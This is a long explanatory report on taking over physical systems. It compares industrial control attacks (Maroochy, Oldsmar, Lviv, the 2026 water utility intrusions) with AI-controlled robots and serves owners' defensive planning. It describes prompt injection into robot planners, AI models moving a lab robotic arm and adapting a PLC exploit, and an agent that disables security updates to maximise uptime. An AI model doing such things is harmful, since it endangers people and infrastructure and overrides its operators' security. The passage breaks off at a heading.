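# Takeover of AI-controlled physical systems: what attacks on industrial control systems teach about defence

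## How machines are controlled, and what changes when an AI gives the commands

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment, such as the controllers in a power station or the signals on a railway. Information technology (IT) handles data, mostly in offices. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks as OT. An industrial control system is the OT of a plant, grid or pipeline, which consists of its sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens.

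For most of the history of operational technology (OT), a person or a fixed program decided what the equipment did. In AI-controlled systems, which now include some robots, vehicles and plant machines, a trained model makes some or all of those decisions. A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than written rules. Attackers have interfered with industrial control systems since at least 2000, and investigators have published a good deal about how they did it. How far that experience applies to a robot depends on how much the two kinds of machine have in common, and the comparison starts with the control loop.

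### The loop in a pumping station

A small station might pump water from a well into a tower. A sensor measures the water level in the tower and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or motors according to a stored program. The program uses set points, which are target values that an operator chooses. For example, the operator could set the pump to start below four metres and stop at six. When the reading drops to 3.9 metres, the PLC switches on the pump motor. The motor is the actuator, meaning the part that acts on the world. The water rises, and when the reading reaches six metres, the PLC switches the motor off. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action comes back as the next reading.

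A person monitors the loop through an operator interface, a screen that shows the level and the state of the pump and accepts new set points. If the screen fails, the PLC keeps running its last program with its last set points. This keeps the process under control when the network fails, but it also means that a program rewritten by an intruder will keep running.

In larger plants, a supervisory control loop may set the target for a lower one. NIST gives cycle times for these loops from milliseconds to minutes. Some processes also have an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the main controller commands. For example, a float switch can shut off the pump before the tower overflows.

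### The loop in a robot

A mobile robot in a warehouse might receive an instruction to carry a blue crate to the loading bay. Its sensors are cameras and joint gauges, and its actuators are motors. In many recent designs, a vision-language-action model connects the two. It takes in images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces movements.

*HWAM* (2026), a design for humanoid robots, splits control between an upper model and a lower controller. The upper model takes the camera picture, the instruction and the robot's current posture, and produces a reference trajectory, the path the body should follow. The lower controller reads the body's sensors in real time, adapts the path to what is physically happening, and drives the joints. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), the upper model produces waypoints, each consisting of a target posture, a gripper setting and a duration.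 A smaller model turns each waypoint into continuous motion, after which the robot looks again and replans. The parts can run at different speeds. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), the planner runs at about ten cycles a second and the controller at about twenty.

Most of the robot's control system resembles the one at the waterworks. The waypoint serves as the set point, and the planner is a supervisory loop. But at the waterworks an operator types the target into a numeric field, while in the robot a model repeatedly derives a new target from a sentence, a picture and whatever else reaches its input.

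*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such robots and defences against them, breaks the loop into a chain of steps. The inputs are the user's task, raw sensor data, and stored or retrieved information such as past exchanges, long-term memory and documents. From these the system estimates the state of the world, reasons internally, makes a plan and produces an action that the machine can carry out. The action changes the state of the robot and then of its surroundings, which the sensors read on the next pass. In the pumping station, the program only compares two numbers between reading and command, and an engineer can print it and check it. In the robot, wrong information can enter at any of these stages and travel down the chain. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker may therefore never need to touch a motor controller,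 because altering information that the model relies on can be enough.

Some robots do not keep the stages separate. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, advises developers to start with a single model and split it only for a reason, such as wanting subtasks that a person can interpret. A defender might prefer to start with a split model, because a single model may expose no plan that anyone could check before the motors move. Even with a split model, the lower controller, the robot's dynamics and contact with objects can all make the real movement differ from the planned one. *HWAM* aims to reduce this difference.

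### The Purdue model and the December 2025 guidance

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers as a hierarchy called the Purdue model. Level 0 touches the physical process, and levels 4 and 5 are the company's ordinary business networks. Engineers can put a barrier at each boundary between levels to stop an infected laptop in the accounts department from reaching a PLC.

The main official guidance on AI in such plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, uses the same hierarchy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and focuses on machine learning, large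 language models and AI agents in critical infrastructure. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether the particular operational technology (OT) site has a case for it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA and its partners describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of data for training models |
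| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Operator interfaces and supervision of one process | Predictive models that spot early equipment faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, archives of process data | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse data from the plant |

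Predictive models, which estimate quantities such as the remaining life of a bearing, typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery. Language models typically stay at levels 4 and 5 and use only exported plant data, if any. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT, and that owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

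A robot with a language model for a planner does not fit this arrangement. It is plainly OT, because the NIST definition that the agencies use covers any programmable device that interacts with the physical environment. But the kind of model that the table puts in the business network sits directly above the robot's motors, and no person can approve ten plans a second. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of layers that suits robots better. The bottom layer holds sensors, actuators and power. Above it are the operating system and middleware (the software that passes messages between components), then perception, planning and control, including any AI model, and at the top cloud services, training data and software updates. The paper presents this as one useful decomposition among several, with logical rather than fixed physical boundaries. In a plant, a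 defender can separate level 3 from level 4 with a firewall in a cabinet, but this is harder in a robot, where the model and the motor drivers may share one body and sometimes one computer.

### What counts as takeover

Takeover means that someone without authority decides what the machine does, for however long. A few seconds are enough.

Stealing data is different from taking over a system. If an intruder copies a waterworks' network diagrams and control logic, the pumps run as before. But the stolen data can help an attacker prepare a takeover and stays useful for years, so CISA and its partners tell owners to protect such engineering data first.

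Loss of service is harder to tell apart from takeover, as attacks on American water utilities in the summer of 2026 show. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice with the Environmental Protection Agency, describes incidents that utilities in at least seven states had reported since 27 July. Intruders reached internet-facing PLCs, changed their network addresses and set passwords on them, and the owners could no longer monitor or command the equipment. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, disconnected them from the cellular network and ran the sites by hand (ASIS International, *OT Experts Call For More Controls*).

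Utilities reported flooding and lost pressure to the FBI. Lost pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Most of this was loss of service, because the intruders locked the owners out but, so far as the notice shows, did not choose what the pumps did next. One organisation, though, found discrepancies at several sites in its ladder logic, the program that a PLC runs. Someone else had rewritten the programs there, so any pump running on them had been taken over. The notice does not describe what the altered programs did.

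An attack is a takeover if the attacker chose what the machine did, regardless of the damage. An intruder who commands a pump to stop has taken it over, but one who cuts its link to the operator has not, even if the pump later stops because it receives no command. Sending false readings also counts as takeover when the attacker chooses them to make the operator take a particular action. NIST lists this among the incidents an operational technology (OT) system may face.

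A model can make mistakes without anyone hijacking it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies about AI agents in IT, gives an example of such a mistake and one of a takeover. In the first, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. Nobody hijacked the agent; its designers gave it a poor goal. In the second, an insider outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. This is a brief takeover, because the insider had no right to give the order.

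An attack and an accidental fault can look identical from outside. Feng and colleagues give the example of a laser range sensor that reports a false obstacle. The cause may be an attacker's laser pulse or an unlucky reflection, and the vehicle swerves either way. An operator should stop the machine in both cases, but has to find and shut out an intruder only if an attacker caused the false reading.

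### Why OT puts safety before secrecy, and keeps its equipment so long

Office security usually starts with keeping data confidential and correct. In OT, according to NIST, integrity (correct commands) and availability (a system that keeps working) come before confidentiality, and safety comes before all three. For example, a stranger who learns the water level in a tower has learned little, but if the pump stays off, the tower will eventually run dry. How soon depends on the plant. In Braham, Minnesota, one of the towns hit in July 2026, the tower usually holds two days' drinking water. Workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes, so residents noticed nothing. Other processes cannot be interrupted, so rebooting, the standard fix in an office, may not be possible.

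This ranking also limits what defenders may do. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, and warns that access controls should not get in the way of people who must reach the controls in an emergency. This concern makes it tempting to leave password protection off. According to the FBI, the July 2026 intruders took advantage of this by turning on password protection themselves and choosing the passwords.

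Long service lives keep insecure equipment in use. NIST puts the lifetime of operational technology (OT) components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for IT. Engineers build the equipment for one particular process, and every change to it means lost production. The vendor and the owner must both test a software update, the owner must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may then need to be validated again. Many older controllers lack the memory for modern security functions, or never had encryption or passwords, and some vendors withdraw support if a customer installs another company's security software. Owners also extend existing systems far more often than they build new ones, so a site can mix equipment of very different ages for decades. An AI planner added to such a plant may send commands to a controller that cannot check who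 sent them.

### What carries over to AI, and what may not

Much of the industrial experience should apply directly. Apart from its model, a robot has the same kinds of parts as a pumping station, and a false image will make it steer wrongly just as a false level reading will make a PLC pump wrongly. The model runs on ordinary computers and networks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems that face many of the same threats, and want owners to protect them within existing security programmes. CISA and its partners even class ladder logic as a form of AI, though nobody trains it, which suggests that they see only a difference of degree between conventional control and AI.

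The evidence for industrial systems and for AI-controlled ones differs, though. The industrial record consists of real incidents in which utilities lost pumps. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots that use large AI models and on related systems, but these come from research papers, and they caution that the number of papers measures researchers' attention, not the likelihood of an attack. Three other differences could also undermine the analogy.

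The most obvious change is that the input becomes open-ended. A set-point field takes a number, and a program can refuse one outside a permitted range. A robot with a language model may act on speech, signs in its surroundings, web pages, its own long-term memory or messages from other robots. This allows prompt injection, in which the model treats text or speech placed in its input as an instruction from its user. If no filter can reliably separate injected instructions from the user's own, defenders will have to rely on checking the actions the model outputs.

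AI systems also vary more in their normal behaviour. A pump's starts and stops follow a pattern, so an odd command stands out. CISA and its partners point out that developers of language models usually build in some randomness, so the same input does not always give the same output, and a model's accuracy can drift as the process around it changes. This variation makes it harder for an alarm to detect departures from normal behaviour. The problem may be smaller at the level of a robot's joints, whose speeds and forces have physical limits whatever the planner commands.

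Manufacturers often sell AI systems as connected products. Feng and colleagues describe update pipelines and data flows that tie a whole fleet of robots to shared models, so one corrupted update might reach every machine at once. PLCs each run their own program at their own site, but they can share a similar weakness when the same company sets up the networks at many sites. In July 2026 alone, CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems, most commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The FBI noticed that third parties had set up the networks of several victims in similar ways, which may have let the intruders repeat one success at the next customer.

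## Deciding which attackers to plan for

The intruders who locked American water utilities out of their controllers in July 2026 needed little skill. Other attackers have spent months studying a single plant. An owner with a limited budget has to decide which kind of attacker to plan for, because a password that stops a casual intruder barely delays someone who has studied the plant.

### Who attacks, and what they want

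Insiders have the easiest access to a control system. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed radio controls on the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia, used a laptop and a radio to command the pumps and release raw sewage into parks and waterways. He did not need a software flaw because he had learned on the job how the pumps were controlled. Owners should count contractors and former staff as insiders, along with the integrators who connect the equipment and often keep remote access to it.

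Criminals mostly want money, and they can stop a plant without touching its controls. In May 2021 a ransomware gang attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, so service stopped even though the attackers had not taken control of the pipeline.

Hacktivists, who break in to make a political point, are harder to place, because a group that looks like one may be tied to a state. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began attacking Israeli-made Unitronics controllers at American sites and left anti-Israeli messages on their screens. The group is an affiliate of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies. The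 agencies count at least 75 compromised devices in that campaign. The group also replaced the controllers' programs with its own code, which still turns up on devices.

States have carried out the most elaborate attacks. Stuxnet, malware that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In December 2015 Russian military hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers by opening circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies, and in December 2025 attackers struck wind and solar farms in Poland. Dragos' *frontier ai in ot defense*, a presentation by a company that sells OT security, dates the first reusable toolkit for attacking industrial control systems to 2021 and reports that states were arming proxies outside government by 2024. A small utility may therefore be attacked by people who have little skill of their own but are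 using a state's tools.

### How seldom intruders affect the machinery

Most intruders in OT networks have caused no physical disruption. According to Dragos's history, attackers spent decades probing these networks, mostly to spy. The campaigns of 2026 have gone further, but they have still reached many more sites than they have disrupted. The seven agencies report that the Iranian-affiliated campaign caused operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases". When ABC News published *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) on 4 August, there had been no widespread disruption of water supply or treatment, though Cybersecurity Dive reported that some utilities had briefly suspended service or dealt with sewage floods. Outside the water sector, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers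 knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days.

A rate, such as one physical effect per hundred intrusions, would be useful, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers because they measure different things. The FBI counted seven states where utilities had reported incidents, while ABC's sources counted at least 12 states with possible intrusions. CISA counted water systems with malicious activity, whether or not it succeeded. Nobody has published a count of takeovers, and some owners may never notice or report an intrusion.

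Luck and local circumstances also limit the damage. The FBI found that the harm to a utility depended on whether the hijacked PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, which model it was, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. An attacker who changes the same setting on two PLCs may disable a monitoring screen in one town and drain a water main in another.

In the worst case that the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury describe, intruders at one American site loaded a program into a PLC that kept its ordinary functions working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. This was a full takeover, much less crude than changing a password, by someone who had learned how the plant worked. The agencies also found altered programs with their shutdown and alarm functions disabled, so that equipment could become dangerous without anyone in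 the control room knowing.

Intruders may rarely cause physical effects for several reasons, and defenders should care which one applies. If intruders hold back because they came to spy, a political decision can change that overnight. The agencies think hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel probably caused the recent escalation. If intruders don't know how to work the machinery, physical effects will stay rare only while that knowledge is hard to get, and AI may be making it easier to get.

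### Oldsmar, and how reports mislead

Owners also plan around famous incidents, and one of the best known may not have been an attack. On 8 February 2021 Bob Gualtieri, the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that someone had remotely entered the control system of the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a town of about 15,000 people. Three days earlier an operator had watched the cursor move across the screen and the set point for sodium hydroxide rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Plants add small amounts of sodium hydroxide, or lye, to make water less acidic, but it causes burns at high concentrations. The operator restored the old value at once. Gualtieri said the water would have taken at least a day to reach anyone's tap and that other checks would probably have caught the change.

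Within days, the FBI, CISA and EPA issued an advisory attributing the change to unidentified attackers. The agencies thought the attackers might have used desktop-sharing software and had probably been helped by weak passwords and an outdated operating system. Oldsmar then became a standard example of how easily a stranger could poison a town's water.

In 2023 Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager at the time, told a conference audience that the incident had been a "non-event". He said that the FBI had found no evidence of access from outside, and that the employee whom the press had praised for catching the intruder had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said only that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. That is a weaker claim than Braithwaite's, because investigators may fail to confirm a real intrusion if the plant kept poor logs.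 Nobody has published evidence that would settle whether there was an intrusion.

Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence that outsiders try to poison water supplies, but it does show a weakness in the plant's controls. Whoever entered the number, the operator interface accepted a dose 111 times the normal one. A limit on the permitted range would have stopped an outsider and a tired employee equally well.

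The episode also suggests caution about early reports of attacks. The first account came from a sheriff's press conference three days after the event, and the federal advisory followed before anyone could have finished an investigation. Corrections took two years and got far less attention. The same caution applies to the 2026 water attacks. Officials and reporters have pointed to Iran, but TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain. Several utilities and agencies have confirmed what the intruders did, so an owner can act on that without waiting to learn who they were.

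### Does AI lower the skill an attacker needs?

To attack a machine, someone has to get into the network, recognise which of its devices matters and work out which command will have an effect. Sometimes they also have to write code that exploits a flaw in a controller's own software, which is specialist work. In 2026 a government warning, a real intrusion and two laboratory tests gave evidence of how much AI helps with each of these tasks.

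*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued on 19 August 2026, warns of a threat to a large family of controllers, some of them built for safety functions. According to the agencies, attackers were searching the internet for exposed or poorly protected S7 controllers in American factories, energy companies, waterworks, chemical plants and food businesses. They used AI to write attack scripts from public information about known flaws, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change the controllers' memory and programs. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance and testing their methods on particular controller models to prepare for later disruption.

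That reading fits the facts the agencies give, but they give few. They name no attacker, count no victims, describe no damage and do not explain how they recognised the scripts as the work of AI. They write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but measure neither. They have nothing to sell, and may hold evidence that they cannot publish. But the public blames them for attacks they failed to warn about, which gives them a reason to warn early and in strong terms. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests OT security and so also benefits from concern about such attacks, told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that time had replaced expertise as the barrier.

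According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an attacker broke into the office network of a water utility in Mexico in January 2026 and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, explore it. Claude identified a server running a platform that passes data between the plant's equipment and its business systems. Pogorelec notes that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got from there into the controls, and no new method of attack. Claude's contribution was to speed up the work and pick out the one server in the office network that might lead to the pumps. Dragos sells protection against this sort of intrusion, but reporting that the attacker didn't reach the controls doesn't help its sales.

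#### Booz Allen's plant in a laboratory

Booz Allen, an American consulting and defence contractor, went further by letting AI models attack a working imitation of a factory. Its isolated network contained hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like a factory's. The testers told the models the subnetwork boundaries but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT.

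The models met the objective in all eight scenarios. In the last one, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. One run went from a compromise of the outer perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. Pogorelec reports that the models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' normal means of communication, as a skilled engineer could have done. The testers compared the models with several specialists working for days.

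The models also got past obstacles that might make a beginner give up. One of them altered the wrong copy of an operator interface, found no change on the screens, and then located the right copy. The same model discovered that a single gateway already had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified, so controlling the gateway would have meant controlling all of them.

Several things limit what an owner can conclude from this. The 16-minute figure comes from one run, not an average. A laboratory plant has no product to spoil and no neighbours to flood, so a wrong move has little consequence for the attacker. The models had to stop for a person's approval before any physical action, so the tests showed how quickly a model can get into position but not what it would have done unsupervised. Some defences also worked for a while, though the models often then found another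 way. Firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers slowed the models or flagged them, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* shows that it sells security monitoring and promotes the Chantilly laboratory to customers, so a test in which the models failed would have been less useful for marketing. Still, the tests did not depend on secret methods, so another laboratory could repeat them, and a plant with default passwords is a fair imitation of many real ones.

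#### Forescout's controller

The security company Forescout tried the harder kind of attack, in which the attacker exploits a flaw in the controller itself. Its researchers had already written a working attack on one PLC made by WAGO, a German manufacturer. They gave Claude that attack, along with the software and a physical unit of a similar WAGO model, and asked it to adapt the attack to that model.

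The AI succeeded only with constant help. The first model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, initially found a different flaw from the one the researchers had in mind, and later got no further than crashing the device. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, showed it where the flaw was, supplied code it asked for and steered it away from false leads. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes in a session spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in usage fees. After that, the model needed only 12 minutes to produce two harmless demonstrations that its code was running on the PLC. When the researchers asked it to build something more capable, one of its attempts permanently destroyed the controller.

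This was one attack on one device, by people who knew the flaw better than almost anyone. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the work faster and more cheaply without AI. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the model had needed help with "what to exploit and how". Forescout sells security products and uses the article to promote its own framework for automated defence, so its emphasis on the difficulty makes the result more believable. However, it did not use the strongest models available. It cites Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of newer models that were finding flaws in large numbers, and it expects the need for human help to fall.

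An attacker who tries to take over a pump without quite knowing how may wreck its programmable logic controller (PLC), and the utility then has to find a replacement whether or not the attacker meant any harm.

#### Where the help counts

The evidence so far suggests that AI helps attackers most in finding their way around a network once they are inside. They often didn't need it to get in, because the owner had left a controller exposed to the internet. In mid-2026, specialists still had to lead the work on flaws deep inside a controller. But an intruder in an unfamiliar plant network used to need someone who knew what all the devices were. In Booz Allen's tests, the models identified them without any engineering documents, and in Mexico, Claude found the promising server.

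There is less evidence that AI lets an amateur cause a particular kind of physical harm. Moving a robotic arm is easier than damaging a process whose equipment shuts itself down when limits are passed, and no attacker in the four cases got past such protection with a model's help. Attackers have disabled alarm and shutdown functions at American sites, but the agencies do not mention AI in describing how they did it.

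### Writing a planning assumption

A planning assumption is a short written statement of who might attack a machine, where they would start, what they could do and how fast. The owner tests every proposed defence against it. Nobody can give the odds of an attack, so it makes more sense to start with the worst thing the machine could do and ask who could make it happen. Forescout similarly advises owners to rank weaknesses by whether an attacker can reach the device, how hard the flaw is to exploit and what the device controls. Planning assumptions for two invented sites might look like this.

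| | Small water utility | Warehouse with mobile robots |
|---|---|---|
| Worst effect | Pumps stop or tanks overflow while the screens look normal | A robot drives or lifts when someone is in its way |
| Likely attackers | Anyone scanning the internet, including state-backed groups | Criminals, former contractors, disgruntled staff |
| Starting point | A modem that an integrator installed | A stolen login to the office network |
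| Skill | Can find the right controller and use its normal commands | Can find the software that directs the robots and use its normal commands |
| Time from entry to command | Minutes | Minutes |
| Also plan for | A broken controller, an operator's mistake | A broken robot, a mistaken instruction |

The utility should not assume that its size protects it. CISA reports that the July 2026 attackers targeted water systems of all sizes, and that even well-run organisations had modems missing from their records. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA also warn that owners may not know about remote access that an outside firm has set up. The utility should therefore assume that it has a forgotten connection until someone has checked that it does not.

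The row for time follows from Booz Allen's result of sixteen minutes in one laboratory run. Other attacks may be slower, but an owner loses little by assuming that speed. A plan that depends on an engineer reading an alert, telephoning a colleague and driving to the site would then be too slow to protect a pump, so something nearer the pump has to limit the damage in the meantime. The water in a tower may give the owner two days to respond, but a moving robot gives no such margin.

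The evidence for the warehouse column is weaker. Liu and colleagues collected attacks on robots from research papers, so the likely attackers are a guess based on the industrial record. We can be more confident that the method transfers, because an intruder who has found the software that directs a fleet can use its ordinary commands, just as the models used the ordinary commands of Booz Allen's controllers. The warehouse also has to plan for a robot that malfunctions without an attacker, and the last row covers both cases.

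Neither site needs to plan in detail for a state that spends a year studying it, though each should be able to run by hand in the worst case. A chemical plant or a large power station does need such a plan. Its owner should assume that attackers have already copied the controllers' programs, as the Iranian-affiliated group did, and that they will try to disable the alarms and shutdown functions before they change anything else. The owner should therefore not rely on any protection that a rewritten PLC program could switch off.

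The entry for skill will go out of date first. Many owners have put off fixing a flaw in a controller because only a specialist could exploit it, and in 2026 that was often still a sound reason. It is worth recording the reason and the date next to the flaw, and checking it again whenever a stronger AI model comes out.

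## Listing every channel through which a machine accepts commands

After deciding which attackers to plan for, an owner next has to find every way those attackers could get a command to the machine. A control interface is any channel through which a machine accepts commands, settings, software or instructions. The operator's screen is the obvious one, but others might include a socket for an engineer's laptop, the vendor's phone app, or a Bluetooth link that somebody used once to set up the Wi-Fi.

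Starting at the part that moves and tracing commands backwards works better than starting from a network diagram, which shows the intended connections, and these may differ from the actual ones. In a warehouse robot, the motors receive commands from a motor driver, which receives them from other devices on the robot's internal network. Some of those devices also have a radio, a maintenance login or a connection to the vendor. For each channel, the assessor records who can reach it, how the receiver checks the sender, and what a sender can do.

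| Channel | Normal use | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Commanding distant pumps, driving a robot by hand | Does the receiver check a secret, or only the format of the message? |
| Setup over short-range wireless | Connecting a new machine to Wi-Fi | Does the link stay open after setup? Do all units share one key? |
| Vendor cloud service | Phone apps, fleet management | Does the service check that an account owns the machine it commands? |
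| Maintenance access | Diagnosis and repair | Which logins came with the machine, and who still has them? |
| Software updates | Fixes and new functions | Does the machine refuse software that the maker did not issue? |
| Internal message bus | Traffic between controllers, or between a robot's parts | Can any device on the bus command the motors? |

Controllers that sit directly on the internet belong on the list, and so do the spoken or written instructions that an AI model receives.

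### Maroochy Shire

Vitek Boden attacked the Maroochy Shire sewer system in 2000 through a radio link. According to Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, the council had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that started and stopped the pumps, sent alarms and took instructions from a control centre. The computers communicated by analogue two-way radio through repeater stations. Boden had supervised the installation for about two years for the contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and the council refused him a job in January 2000.

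Soon afterwards, pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the control centre, and the centre lost contact with some stations. Because the system was new, the council suspected a faulty installation. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the settings kept changing. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) explains that the engineers could not see why because the system kept no log of the messages it carried.

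In February Hunter Watertech began to record the radio traffic. Its investigator, Mr Yager, traced corrupt messages to station 14, inspected it and found it working. He concluded that somebody had another station computer that used the same number, so he changed the real station's number to 3. Any further message from 14 then had to be false. On 16 March he detected the intruder and briefly blocked the false messages. The intruder switched to number 1, and Yager's computer lost its connection to the network for a short time.

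Yager's trick could not work for long because a station number does not prove who sent a message, and anyone with the equipment could use a different one.

The central computer could no longer control the pumps properly, so the council sent workers to run them by hand, but they could not keep up. On 26 March a station overflowed, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area before reaching a tidal canal. On 23 April the intruder disabled the alarms at four stations, using the number 4. Police already had Boden under surveillance and stopped his car that night. In it they found a laptop, a radio tuned to the repeaters' frequencies and a station computer set to number 4. Idaho National Laboratory puts the cost at 176,000 Australian dollars for the council and more than 500,000 for Hunter Watertech. Faults did not return to their normal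 level until October.

The missing proof of identity also complicated the trial. Boden pointed to identical messages from other station numbers and argued that a malfunction or an employee's mistake could have produced all of them. Engineers had to testify that maintenance staff had sent the messages from the other station numbers while trying to undo the damage. According to the court record at Queensland Judgments, Boden received two years in prison, and in 2002 the appeal court set aside six of the convictions but did not change the sentence.

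Abrams and Weiss conclude that the council had no cyber defences, and that checking the identity of users and devices would have been the main remedy. They warn that someone as knowledgeable as Boden might have defeated such controls. His station computer was genuine Hunter Watertech equipment, and if it had held a valid key, the network would have accepted it until somebody noticed it was missing and cancelled the key.

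### Lviv

In January 2024 attackers interfered with the heating of Lviv, in western Ukraine, by sending commands over a computer network to the controllers of Lvivteploenergo, a company that heats apartment buildings from central plants. The controllers, made by ENCO, took commands in Modbus, a message format for industrial equipment that dates to the 1970s (Axios, *A malware strain is threatening critical services*, 2024). Modbus messages usually carry no proof of who sent them (Conway and Parsons, *What's the Scoop on FrostyGoop*), so anyone with access to the control network can send commands directly to the controllers.

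The attackers' commands caused false measurements and malfunctions. According to Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop*, they may have entered through a flaw in a router at the edge of the network, which was not segmented enough to keep them away from the controllers. They also installed older firmware, the software built into a device, on some of the company's equipment. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) describes this as a way to impair the operators' view of the process. Repairs took almost two days in sub-zero temperatures.

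Accounts differ on how many people lost heat. Ukraine's security service gave a figure of more than 600 households, according to The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*. Dragos, which got its details from a branch of the same service, writes that the plant served over 600 apartment buildings. The larger figure seems more likely, because local media placed the outage in Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people.

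Three months later, Dragos found malware it called FrostyGoop in a public collection of samples. A settings file associated with the malware contained the address of an ENCO controller, and Dragos concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had used FrostyGoop in Lviv. Defenders don't need to know for certain whether they did, because any program that writes Modbus messages could have done the same. According to Conway and Parsons, the attackers sent their commands from their own computers, so antivirus software inside the company would have found nothing.

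In both Maroochy and Lviv, the equipment treated any well-formed command as authorised. The pumping stations and heating controllers worked as designed. No update to the Lviv controllers would have helped, because the attackers exploited no flaw in them. An assessor who lists only known software flaws would therefore have passed both systems. A more revealing test is to send a command from an unfamiliar device to a spare unit, away from the running plant, and see whether the unit carries it out.

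### The same faults in robots

In 2017 the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen robots, including industrial arms and humanoids, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. Some robots had network services that anyone could use without logging in, and some accepted updates without checking where they came from. Four of the six vendors replied. Two promised fixes but never delivered them, and one flaw was fixed more than a year later.

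IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes a second investigation, with the robot security company Alias Robotics. An AI agent, guided by humans, examined a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, and found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. None of the machines had the basic protections IOActive had recommended nine years earlier. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands from strangers up to 70 metres away. Its maker, Hypershell, replied that it was not taking reports from outside researchers.

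Both companies sell robot security work, and three consumer products do not represent the whole industry, but a broader count gives a similar picture. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) summarises a database of known flaws published in December 2026 by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found evidence of a fix for only about half of the 255, compared with 90% for AI software. Researchers chose which flaws to look for and publish, so these figures do not show what share of robots is at risk.

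#### Setup over short-range wireless

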